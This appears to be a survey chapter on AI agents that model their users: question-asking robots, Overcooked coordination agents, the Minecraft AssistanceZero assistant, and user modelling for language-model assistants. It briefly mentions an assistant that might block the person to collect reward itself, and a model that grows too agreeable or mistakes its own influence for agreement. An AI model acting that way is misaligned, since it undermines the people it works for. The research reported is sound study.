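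In a stricter test with ten other people, the robot had to learn three preferences in a sorting task, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After the robot asked 12 informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned any of the preferences. After 12 combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the other two but not the cup preference.

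In a dish-stacking task, ten people answered a robot's questions and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With informative questions, people never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. With combined questions, they stopped after about six, although the robot didn't learn any faster. They gave about half as many answers because they had a better sense of when to stop, and a comparison of learning speed alone would miss this benefit. The sample was small, and the 12-question limit makes the exact size of the reduction uncertain.

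Real people thus struggled with the kind of question that the simulated car customer could interpret. They may simply assume that someone who asks about a thing doesn't know it. *How do we interpret questions?* reports that adults mostly interpret questions by tracking what the speaker knows, even when the speaker has no reason to be aware of their own ignorance. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018), participants rarely came up with the most informative question but strongly preferred it when they judged questions from others. Working out an unknown belief from a question is probably harder than recognising a good question.

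A question can also do harm if people don't realise it is a question. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), nine people taught a robot to recognise arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "snowman" made of two circles. For seven of them, the robot asked about new arrangements by pointing, looking at a group of shapes and lighting its ears in a colour. Only two of the seven realised it was asking a question.

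| Group | People | Accuracy of what the robot learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the robot's questions | 2 | 93.8% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 79.5% | 25 minutes |
| Misunderstood the questions | 5 | 70.8% | 32 minutes |

The people who misunderstood gave uninformative examples 30% of the time, compared with 16% for those who saw no questions, but these groups are far too small for firm conclusions. Chao and colleagues suggest that the gestures misled the first group about how the robot learned and kept them from teaching systematically.

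### Saying it in words

A robot that can talk could tell people what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for aspects of a task that vary widely between a person's demonstrations. If someone carries a mug at many different distances from a laptop, they may not care about the distance, or may not have paid attention to it. The robot says it is unsure how to handle the distance and asks for more demonstrations.

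In a trial, 12 people guided a robot arm under three conditions: the robot named the aspect it was unsure about, showed its current behaviour or gave no guidance. People who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem, while those who heard the robot name it overwhelmingly focused on the right aspect. The robot learned better rewards on average only when it named the aspect.

However, this improvement depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed that people had attended to the aspect it named, and gave that aspect more weight. Without this weighting, the rewards got slightly worse. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation also didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right aspect,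 so the trial didn't test the effect of naming the wrong one.

The card-sorting program by Callaghan and colleagues, which models the teacher, also corrects the teacher's mistaken ideas about what the program knows. It adds each correction to a statement about its own belief, such as "I think the Class is Shape". After two statements, people chose more informative cards when teaching this program than when teaching two versions that could also make two statements at once, but only about their own beliefs (p < 0.003 against each version). The extra statement alone therefore doesn't explain why people taught this program more informatively.

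Participants could earn a bonus by ending the lesson as soon as the program had learned the rule, which tested whether they could tell what it knew. Neither the number of unnecessary cards they placed nor the total teaching time differed significantly between the programs. Many wrote that the programs were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. The task may have been too simple to show a larger benefit.

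### When a question is really a hint

Nested beliefs could make an agent harder to understand, because the same question may then be a request for information or a hint about what the agent knows. Keurulainen and colleagues write the test for telling these apart as a Bayes factor:

BF = P(question | agent is asking for information) / P(question | agent is showing its belief)

Each probability is an average over the beliefs the agent might have. A Bayes factor above 1 suggests a real question, and one below 1 suggests a rhetorical question. Suppose an agent would ask a certain obvious question 1% of the time if it wanted information and 20% of the time if it wanted to show its belief. The Bayes factor is 0.05, so a person who started with even odds would be 95% sure that the question was rhetorical.

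People can misread a question when the answer is obvious to them but not to the agent. A customer who wants a $40,000 car may find it absurd that a site asks whether they would prefer one for $5,000, and could take the question as a hint when the site doesn't know the answer. Conversely, a person who takes every question literally will think an agent is ignorant when it is trying to show its knowledge. The dish-stacking robot reduces this risk by showing what it knows in both options, so people don't have to work out why it asked.

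Questions that convey a belief may also influence the answer. *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) found that young children were more likely to change their answer to a repeated question if the person asking seemed to know the answer. If adults respond to a confident agent in the same way, the agent could mistake its own influence for agreement.

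An agent could guard against some of these misunderstandings by estimating what the person believes about it. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019), people moved an avatar past a virtual agent, and their choices partly revealed how they thought the agent worked. But the agent still needs a starting assumption about people's beliefs. *Artificial theory of mind in human-in-the-loop* (Katt and Kaski, 2025) lists what that assumption should be as an open question and notes that its simulated users don't always behave intuitively.

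The trials don't show that nested beliefs make agents more confusing. But Habibian and colleagues' robot took people's answers literally, and the card-sorting program made statements instead of asking rhetorical questions. A full test would need an agent that both uses questions to show its beliefs and accounts for people choosing their answers to steer it.

### Showing people the model itself

Designers can avoid this guesswork by displaying the agent's model of the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this for a chatbot based on Llama 2, an open language model, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to estimate the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot's internal activity. A panel next to the conversation shows the estimates. If the user corrects one,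 the system shifts the internal activity to match the correction, and the chatbot answers again.

Nineteen people used the system to get advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The probes had been 94% to 98% accurate for the same traits on conversations written by language models. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were 58.6% accurate for women and 70.4% accurate for men.

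An estimate can be wrong about the user and still explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classed him as a woman. Other participants changed the estimates themselves. When one set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut a requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses. These biases would have been hard to discover from the chatbot's questions or from a single answer.

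Participants strongly wanted to see the user model, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. But five said seeing the estimates was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its estimates were right, although a chatbot can describe a user correctly and still give bad advice. Most participants were students or researchers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the panel helped people predict what the chatbot would do.

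## Do agents trained with a model of people work better with real people?

An agent that works with someone has to fit its actions around theirs, often without asking or explaining anything. Agents trained only with copies of themselves do this badly, but training them with a model of human play helps. In the best-studied test, a cooking game, training with varied artificial partners has sometimes worked better than training with a human model, even though it used no human data. A human model seems more useful when only the person knows the goal. In one such test, an assistant trained with a human model helped 16 people build Minecraft houses it had never seen.

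### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. A person and an agent play two cooks who share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it, earning the team 20 points per soup. Both know the goal, so the agent only has to anticipate which job the person will do next and which way they will walk.

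Game-playing agents usually train by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In their example, an agent that plans for the worst case expects 3 points but gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that assumes its partner will play perfectly expects 8 points but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

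Researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to imitate the players, then had an agent learn by playing with this human model. In the trial, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than one trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and one trained in a population of agents that learned together (p < 0.01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two, where imitation had produced a poor human model.

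The other agents behaved rigidly. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they waited at it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and sometimes gave way itself.

A human model can also make an agent brittle. Carroll and colleagues built another agent that planned each move by looking up what its human model would do. The agent did well with a simulated person who matched the model exactly, but got stuck in loops when the person behaved differently.

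### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The players trained to imitate people were erratic, so an agent that practised with them saw more situations, and this may have helped it more than their resemblance to people. The researchers thought this unlikely, because the agent from the population had also practised with several partners and still did badly. But agents that learn together tend to end up playing the same way, so those partners may have added little variety.

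In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the partners separately. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents by self-play, and each develops its own habits. It saves three copies of each agent, from the start, middle and end of training, to represent a beginner, an average player and an expert. A final agent then practises with all 96 copies. The copies no longer learn, so the final agent has to adapt to them.

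In a trial with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a model of people (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to all three. With a simulated person, the agent's team served an average of 10.6 soups when the agent had practised with the less skilled copies as well as experts, compared with 4.7 when it had practised only with experts.

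A later trial partly reversed this result. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 80 people play one-minute games in two difficult kitchens. In the first, the cooks can carry onions around a central counter or pass them across it. The second adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the soup.

| Practice partners | Human data | Score, first kitchen | Score, second kitchen |
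|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Population rewarded for variety | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Human model | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated partners | Some | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The human model beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, but a more varied artificial population beat the human model in the first.

Both trials put the losing method at somewhat of a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen for their human model, compared with about 16 in the original work. Liang and colleagues gave Fictitious Co-Play eight separately trained agents instead of 32. Which method does better may therefore depend on how much data or variety each one gets, as well as on the kitchen.

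The generated partners in the last row combine both approaches. A network learns from recorded games to describe a player's style with 16 numbers and to play in that style. Changing the numbers produces new partners, including some with styles between those of the recorded players. Liang and colleagues first trained this network on games between artificial agents, then adjusted it with a few dozen human games and chose numbers close to those typical of people. In the first kitchen, the agent trained with these partners scored significantly higher than the other three in the table. In the second, its lead over the agent trained with the plain human model was not significant (p = 0.43).

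### Varied kitchens

More recent work supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) expanded the training to include situations that an unknown partner might create. They concluded that agents fail with new partners largely because they end up in unfamiliar situations, and that the original game is therefore not a suitable test of cooperation with strangers.

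Carroll and colleagues also suggested training a single agent in many kitchens, since self-play might then produce more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) did this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agent practised only with itself, yet scored higher with people than did agents that had practised with a population of partners.

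In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. In a trial with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained by self-play in many kitchens. Four of the five had trained in the kitchens used for the test, but the new agent had not. Participants also rated the new agent as more adaptive and less frustrating.

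This agent used no human data, but it still learned something like a model of people. During training it had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. It could then predict people's movements better than chance. Its internal activity also reflected how skilled its partner was, and it adjusted its actions to match. When one pot held two onions and another held one, the agent with a skilled partner added its onion to the pot with one, apparently expecting the partner to finish it. With a beginner, it filled the other pot so that at least one soup started cooking. When trained without the prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with other artificial agents, though the researchers did not repeat this comparison with people.

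An agent can therefore cooperate well in Overcooked without human data, but a model of its partner may still help. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent trained with an imitation of human players, so it is unclear whether human data would add anything to such varied training.

### When only the person knows the goal

Both cooks in Overcooked know what to make, but an assistant often has to work out what the person wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied this problem as an assistance game, the kind of game that Milli and Dragan used in their proof. Formally, it consists of:

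- states s, and probabilities for how each state follows from the last
- actions a_H for the person and a_R for the assistant
- possible goals θ, of which only the person sees the true one
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- probabilities for the starting state and the goal.

The person acts by a rule π_H(a_H | s, θ), which can depend on the goal. The assistant's rule π_R(a_R | h) can depend only on the history h, meaning everything that has happened so far. The value of a pair of rules is the total reward they can expect:

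J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)],

where the sum runs over the time steps t. Designers can't choose how people behave, so they put a human model in place of π_H and look for the assistant that gets the most reward with it. Planning under this kind of uncertainty is hard in general, and earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a task in which a person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, a video game where players place and break blocks. The task has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant doesn't. The houses come from a collection that people designed freely, and the researchers set some aside for testing only.

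The reward measures progress. If d is the smallest number of place and break actions needed to finish the house, then

reward = d(before) − d(after).

A correct action earns 1 point and a wrong one usually loses 1. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would punish progress.) Suppose a space either needs a plank or should stay empty. If the assistant is 80% sure it needs a plank, placing one earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If it is only 30% sure, placing one loses an average of 0.4 points, so it should wait and watch. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, need little information, while others, such as the final decorations, depend on details the assistant can hardly guess.

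This reward depends on the real goal, not on anyone's approval, so an assistant gains nothing by making bad work look good. But during training, the simulation has to know the goal to calculate the reward.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. An agent trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the design, but it didn't learn to help build one when the design was hidden from it.

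They think the rewards were too noisy. The assistant's reward also includes the points that the person gains or loses, regardless of what the assistant does. Even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing or breaking a block tends to be a mistake, so PPO learned to do almost nothing.

| Assistant | Simulated person's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
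|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best variant | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

The best variant had an extra incentive to place the right kind of block and received rewards only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might prevent the person from acting to earn the points itself.

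Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which house they want, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network has four outputs:

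- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward to expect from now on
- which kind of block belongs in each space of the finished house
- what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations. In each one, it:

1. picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely tried
2. draws a response from its prediction of what the person will do
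3. works out the new state and estimates the reward
4. repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, then estimates the future reward from there and updates its view of the earlier actions.

Because it doesn't know the goal, it averages the reward over all the goals it considers possible:

estimated reward = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) · P(θ | h′),

where h′ is the history including the two new actions. This is the plank calculation, applied to every space at once.

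In training, the program can compare its predicted house with the real one, block by block, even if the assistant has done nothing. This gives a much clearer signal than the reward alone. But when Laidlaw and colleagues added a prediction of the house to PPO, the assistant's share fell from 7% to 3%, so the prediction seems to help only if the agent also plans with it. An AssistanceZero assistant without memory contributed nothing, presumably because much of the evidence about the house comes from the person's earlier actions.

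The search matters mainly during training. After training, an assistant that acted on the network's first output, without searching, still built 27% of the house.

### Eight models of a builder

The assistant learns by playing with a simulated person, so its usefulness depends on how closely the simulation resembles real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned by trial and error to build as well as possible, and one of these had added randomness that approximates Boltzmann rationality.

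Three other models learned to imitate people from 18 recorded games by five people. In nine of the games the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped. One model learned from the solo games, one from the games with help, and one from all 18.

The last three used a method called piKL, which combines imitation with planning. It searches for actions that make progress on the house but favours those that are more likely under the imitation model.

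The researchers measured how well each model predicted people's actions and how fast it built houses alone. The first column below shows the typical probability that a model gave to a person's next action, converted from its prediction score.

| Human model | Probability given to next action | Finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, with randomness | 0.0005% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
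| Near-optimal, with search | 0.1% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation (three models) | 12–15% | 13–18% | 30–41% | 58–71% |
| Imitation and planning (three models) | 11–14% | 40–44% | 66–75% | 82–92% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The near-optimal models built far too fast and predicted people's actions very badly. One likely reason is that people can build the same house in many different orders, while these models strongly favour a few. The imitation models predicted people's next actions well, but their small errors added up over a long game, so they built too slowly. Adding planning to the imitation models largely fixed their slow building and made their predictions only slightly worse.

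The balance between imitation and planning needed tuning. With more weight on planning, the model that used all 18 games built faster than people in the first ten minutes but predicted their actions less well. With more weight on imitation, it finished only 65% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models helped most overall, and those trained with the near-optimal models helped least. As in Milli and Dragan's example, the model that predicted people best was not the most useful one.

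This comparison used only simulated people. Three of the eight test partners were combined models, which probably favoured assistants trained with that kind of model. Only one of the eight assistants later worked with real people, so the study doesn't show directly that training with a more realistic human model makes an assistant more helpful to real people.

The chosen human model is also simple in that it plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never acts to inform the assistant. In terms of the five levels, the simulated person is close to a literal teacher and the assistant is close to a literal learner. Any benefit therefore comes from modelling how people build, rather than what they think the assistant knows.

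### Sixteen people and sixteen houses

With the chosen human model, the assistant cut the simulated person's place and break actions by 27%, from 245 to 179, and built 26% of the house itself. The share of the house that was finished rose slightly, from 90% to 93%.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant trained the way developers first train chatbots. A network learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the goal, then learned to imitate the expert who had helped in the recorded games. This assistant built only 3% of the house and saved the simulated person about four actions.

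In the trial with real people, 16 participants each built a different house that the assistant had never seen. They built it once for practice, then four more times in varying order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
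| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions to place and break blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. A correction like this is informative even if the person only meant to remove a block, which may be why the assistant could learn from it without a model of teaching.

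This is good evidence that the assistant works reliably with new people and new goals. The human model came from only five people, yet the assistant helped 16 others with houses outside its training set. But all the goals were small Minecraft houses, and every participant had an exact blueprint. Someone who designs a house as they go may change their mind, and the assistant would then have to notice that its earlier evidence no longer applies.

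The comparison with current training methods is weaker. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recordings of the expert to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings. They also didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that it would be hard to apply here because annotators would have to compare single actions. More than half of those are movements, and it is difficult to judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They also say that imitation alone often comes close to the full method in language models. We still don't know whether an assistant trained on people's ratings of longer stretches of play would have done as well.

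The trial also leaves the question from Overcooked unanswered for this task, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant with a large, varied population of artificial builders. The two near-optimal models show that artificial builders can be poor training partners, but these two fast builders are much less varied than the 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play.

### Later assistants

As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the Minecraft trial, but researchers have extended the theory and tested a related assistant in another setting.

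*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat many times. The algorithms guarantee about 63% of the reward that the best possible pair of rules would earn, minus a total shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when there are 16 times as many rounds, or only four times as many if both players share a source of random numbers. However, the person has to follow an algorithm too, which real users won't do.

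*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines games in which the robot's conclusion depends on the person's whole way of acting. In its block-building example, the person can place the next block on top or to the side. What the robot should learn from a block on the side depends on where the person would have put it if they had wanted the other structure. A teacher-aware learner reasons this way, but AssistanceZero's human model leaves this reasoning out.

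Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained a small language model to help with household tasks in a simulator. It watches what a person does, lists several goals they might have and gives each a probability. Another language model then judges how well each goal explains the person's actions and how plausible it is. The training reward is

Σ q · [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q · log q,

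where q is the probability that the assistant gives to each goal. The last term rewards it for keeping an open mind. If two goals are equally plausible and explain the actions equally well, giving each 50% earns 0.69 more than betting everything on one.

With simulated people, the assistant made tasks 19.1% faster. The gain fell to 10.3% when the assistant could consider only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% without the last term. An assistant that commits to a goal too early may fetch the wrong things and have to start again.

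Twelve people from one university also tried it on four tasks. The trained model sped them up by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before this training. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger general model with no special training for the task, sped them up by 23.4%, which was not significantly different from the trained model's result (p = 0.24). A capable general model may therefore already know enough about ordinary household goals to be useful. But in a simpler simulated task, bringing two coloured blocks together, Gemini 3 Flash gave no speed-up because its guesses about the goal kept changing and the helper kept switching direction. The small trained models sped up the same task by 23% to 24.5%.

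## Does explicit user modelling improve language-model assistants?

Modelling the user has improved assistants in tests with simulated users. A coding agent solved more than three times as many tasks when a second agent kept a record of the user, and another assistant improved when it learned to predict the replies to its drafts. But real users have tried only the coding system, in a study without a comparison group. A separate user model may also add little if general models such as Gemini 3 Flash can already infer what people want, and a model of what users like can make an assistant too agreeable.

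### What language models already infer

Recent models do well when given the relevant facts. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) found that models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while newer ones matched people at modelling what others know. Models have more trouble using this knowledge. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they match people on fixed tests of theory of mind, but they don't reliably turn beliefs into actions and often need an explicit prompt to do so. In the block-building game by Bila and colleagues, two models identified one speaker's incomplete instructions as less reliable but hardly changed how often they asked her questions.

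People also leave a lot out of everyday conversations with chatbots. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people used chatbots for tasks they chose themselves, and privately noted why they sent messages and what they thought of the answers. One person who asked for help preparing for a trip was anxious because they had little experience of travelling abroad, but the message didn't mention this.

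Three leading models then tried to infer these thoughts from the conversations. A judge model compared each guess with the person's own note on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The guesses averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages revealed only 450. Writing notes may have made people more critical than usual, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, but a model that sees only the messages probably misses many complaints.

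A separate user model could therefore help by supplying information from outside the current conversation, or by making the assistant act on what it has already inferred.

### A second agent that remembers the user

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the first approach to a coding agent. For example, if a developer asks for a program that collects data from websites, the agent has to choose among several software libraries. The developer may have shown a preference weeks ago, in a session the agent can no longer see.

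One agent writes the code and a second one keeps a record of the user in three layers:

1. transcripts of all earlier sessions
2. an analysis of each session, covering what the user wanted, how they communicated and which coding practices they preferred
3. an overall profile that combines these analyses.

The coding agent can send the second agent a question along with the current session. The second agent always sees the overall profile and can search the other two layers before replying with suggestions. It updates the record after the session. Because it models the user's goals and preferences, but not what the user thinks the agent knows, it is closer to level 2 than to level 4 of the five levels.

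Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 500 real software problems from a standard collection called SWE-bench. They replaced the detailed problem descriptions with vague requests. A user simulator, a program that plays the user in training or testing, had access to the full description and could answer questions. A problem counted as solved if the agent's code passed its automatic tests.

In the first test, all the simulated users followed the same instructions. In the second, each followed one of 15 profiles based on real developers and came with 20 earlier sessions. A user who disliked long exchanges might answer only one question, or refuse to answer if the agent asked too many. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4 as both agents:

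| Test | Coding agent alone | With the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requests | 51.9% | 63.4% |
| Individual users with histories | 18.1% | 59.7% |

(The paper's introduction prints 13.5% and 57.4% for the second row, but the abstract and results section agree on the figures above.)

The coding agent alone did far worse when users had individual habits, while the pair did almost as well as before. The automatic tests check whether the code works, not whether it suits the user's taste, so the record probably helped mainly by showing the agent how to get missing details from each user, such as by asking a terse person one good question instead of five. The wording of the requests also differed between the two tests, so users' habits may not explain the whole drop.

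### Is it the record or the second agent?

Access to the history alone does not explain the gain. In one control, a coding agent that could search the old transcripts directly did worse than the two-agent system with each of the three coding models tested. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching even lowered the share of solved tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a smaller trial with 100 tasks, a single agent that handled both the coding and the user modelling solved 27.17%.

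Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to turn old conversations into concrete guidance, and that doing this while coding overloads it. However, they did not test a second agent that gave advice without any record of the user, so part of the gain may come from having another agent look at the task.

The second agent costs much less than the first. A coding session cost $1.08 on average, and consulting Claude Sonnet 4 as the second agent added $0.17, or about 16%. Using the much smaller GPT-5 nano instead added $0.02 per session, and the system solved 38.0% of a sample of 100 tasks, roughly half of the improvement seen with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures cover the second agent's work during a task, so updating the record afterwards probably costs extra.

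### Seventeen developers

Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, the second agent made 174 suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping code changes small. Developers accepted 86% of them, 74.1% unchanged and 12.1% after editing.

The researchers examined 50 of the suggestions in detail. The second agent did best when a request left some things open but included technical context, and much worse when the request was extremely vague. It typically reported 90–95% confidence in suggestions that developers accepted, and often less, such as 70%, in those they rejected. A designer could use these confidence scores to withhold suggestions that developers are likely to reject.

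The study did not compare developers working with and without the second agent, and Zhou and colleagues make no broad claims about productivity. A high acceptance rate shows that the suggestions fitted what developers wanted, but not that they changed the result. One developer said the suggestions helped them write out rules they had already given in earlier conversations. That saves effort, but a file of standing instructions might save as much.

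### Rewarding the whole conversation

A user model can also work on a shorter timescale, by anticipating how the user will respond to the next message. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in standard training, which usually rewards each response separately and so favours answering immediately over asking what the user needs.

They instead reward a response according to how the conversation turns out. A user simulator continues the conversation several times from that response, for a few turns each, and the reward is the average score of the results:

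reward(response) = average of (task success + interactivity − length penalty)

Another language model rates the interactivity, and the length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. The human model here is the simulator. The assistant uses it only in training and has no separate user model afterwards.

With simulated users, the trained assistants scored an average of 18.5% higher on the tasks than the best untrained version. The absolute gains were often small. In coding, for example, the pass rate rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. Training the assistants to look ahead also worked better than rewarding only the immediate response, so the improvement did not come just from extra training.

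Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with different assistants. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This is the best evidence so far that training an assistant with simulated users can help real ones, at least when they write documents.

### Predicting the reply before sending the draft

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, put the prediction inside the assistant. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, submit its last draft as the final answer or write a new draft. When it writes a new draft, it:

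1. writes a version that the user doesn't see
2. predicts how the user would reply to it
3. revises the draft if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, then predicts again, with up to three revisions
4. shows the user the last version.

In training, the user simulator replies to the draft it sees. After the conversation, it also supplies the replies it would have given to the hidden drafts. The assistant learns to predict all of these by reducing

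prediction loss = −average of log P(next word of the reply | conversation, drafts and the reply so far)

This is the same kind of loss used to train a reward model, averaged over all the replies. The actual calculation uses tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reinforcement learning also rewards the assistant for the final result, minus a small penalty for the effort it requires from the user.

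The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using a larger model to simulate the user. In the scores below, mathematics is the percentage of problems solved, coding is the percentage of automatic tests passed, and writing is a measure of overlap with a target document.

| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
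| Drafting and revising, without prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Full method without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |

In mathematics, the full method raised the score from 74.1% to 79.6%, but about two-thirds of this gain remained without prediction training. In coding and writing, removing prediction training eliminated all or nearly all of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. The standard errors are about 1.7 points in mathematics and 3 in coding, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons, with and without the effort penalty.

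The mathematics task may be a poor test of user modelling. Its simulated user can tell whether an answer is right, and the conversation ends as soon as the assistant gives the right one. Predicting the user's objection is then much like the assistant checking its own work, which it can do without knowing anything about the user.

The full method also needed 8% fewer replies from the user in coding and 17% fewer in writing than the same drafting procedure without prediction training. The assistant trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped after its first document, so the full method took more of the user's time than that baseline but produced a better document.

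The effort figures leave out the hidden drafts, which makes sense for measuring the user's time, but the drafts still take computation. In mathematics, the assistant showed the user an average of 541 tokens per conversation, but it could write up to 9,728 tokens of drafts and predictions in a single round. The baseline had the same limit per round.

When Zeng and colleagues changed the training so that the assistant asked more questions, its score fell in all three tasks, by about 7 points in mathematics. After the normal training, it asked no questions in mathematics and very few in coding, but questions made up a third of its actions in the writing task, where the request left most of the document unspecified.

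Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, ran a similar comparison in simulated negotiations and other social situations. Their agent writes notes on both parties' beliefs, wishes and feelings before it speaks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.88 out of 10 for reaching goals when trained on successful utterances alone, and 7.48 when trained on the notes as well. Language models played both parties and judged the results.

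### Better test scores, same conversations

Improving a model's theory of mind in general seems to help less. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models in conversations. These methods raise models' scores on fixed tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about the characters.

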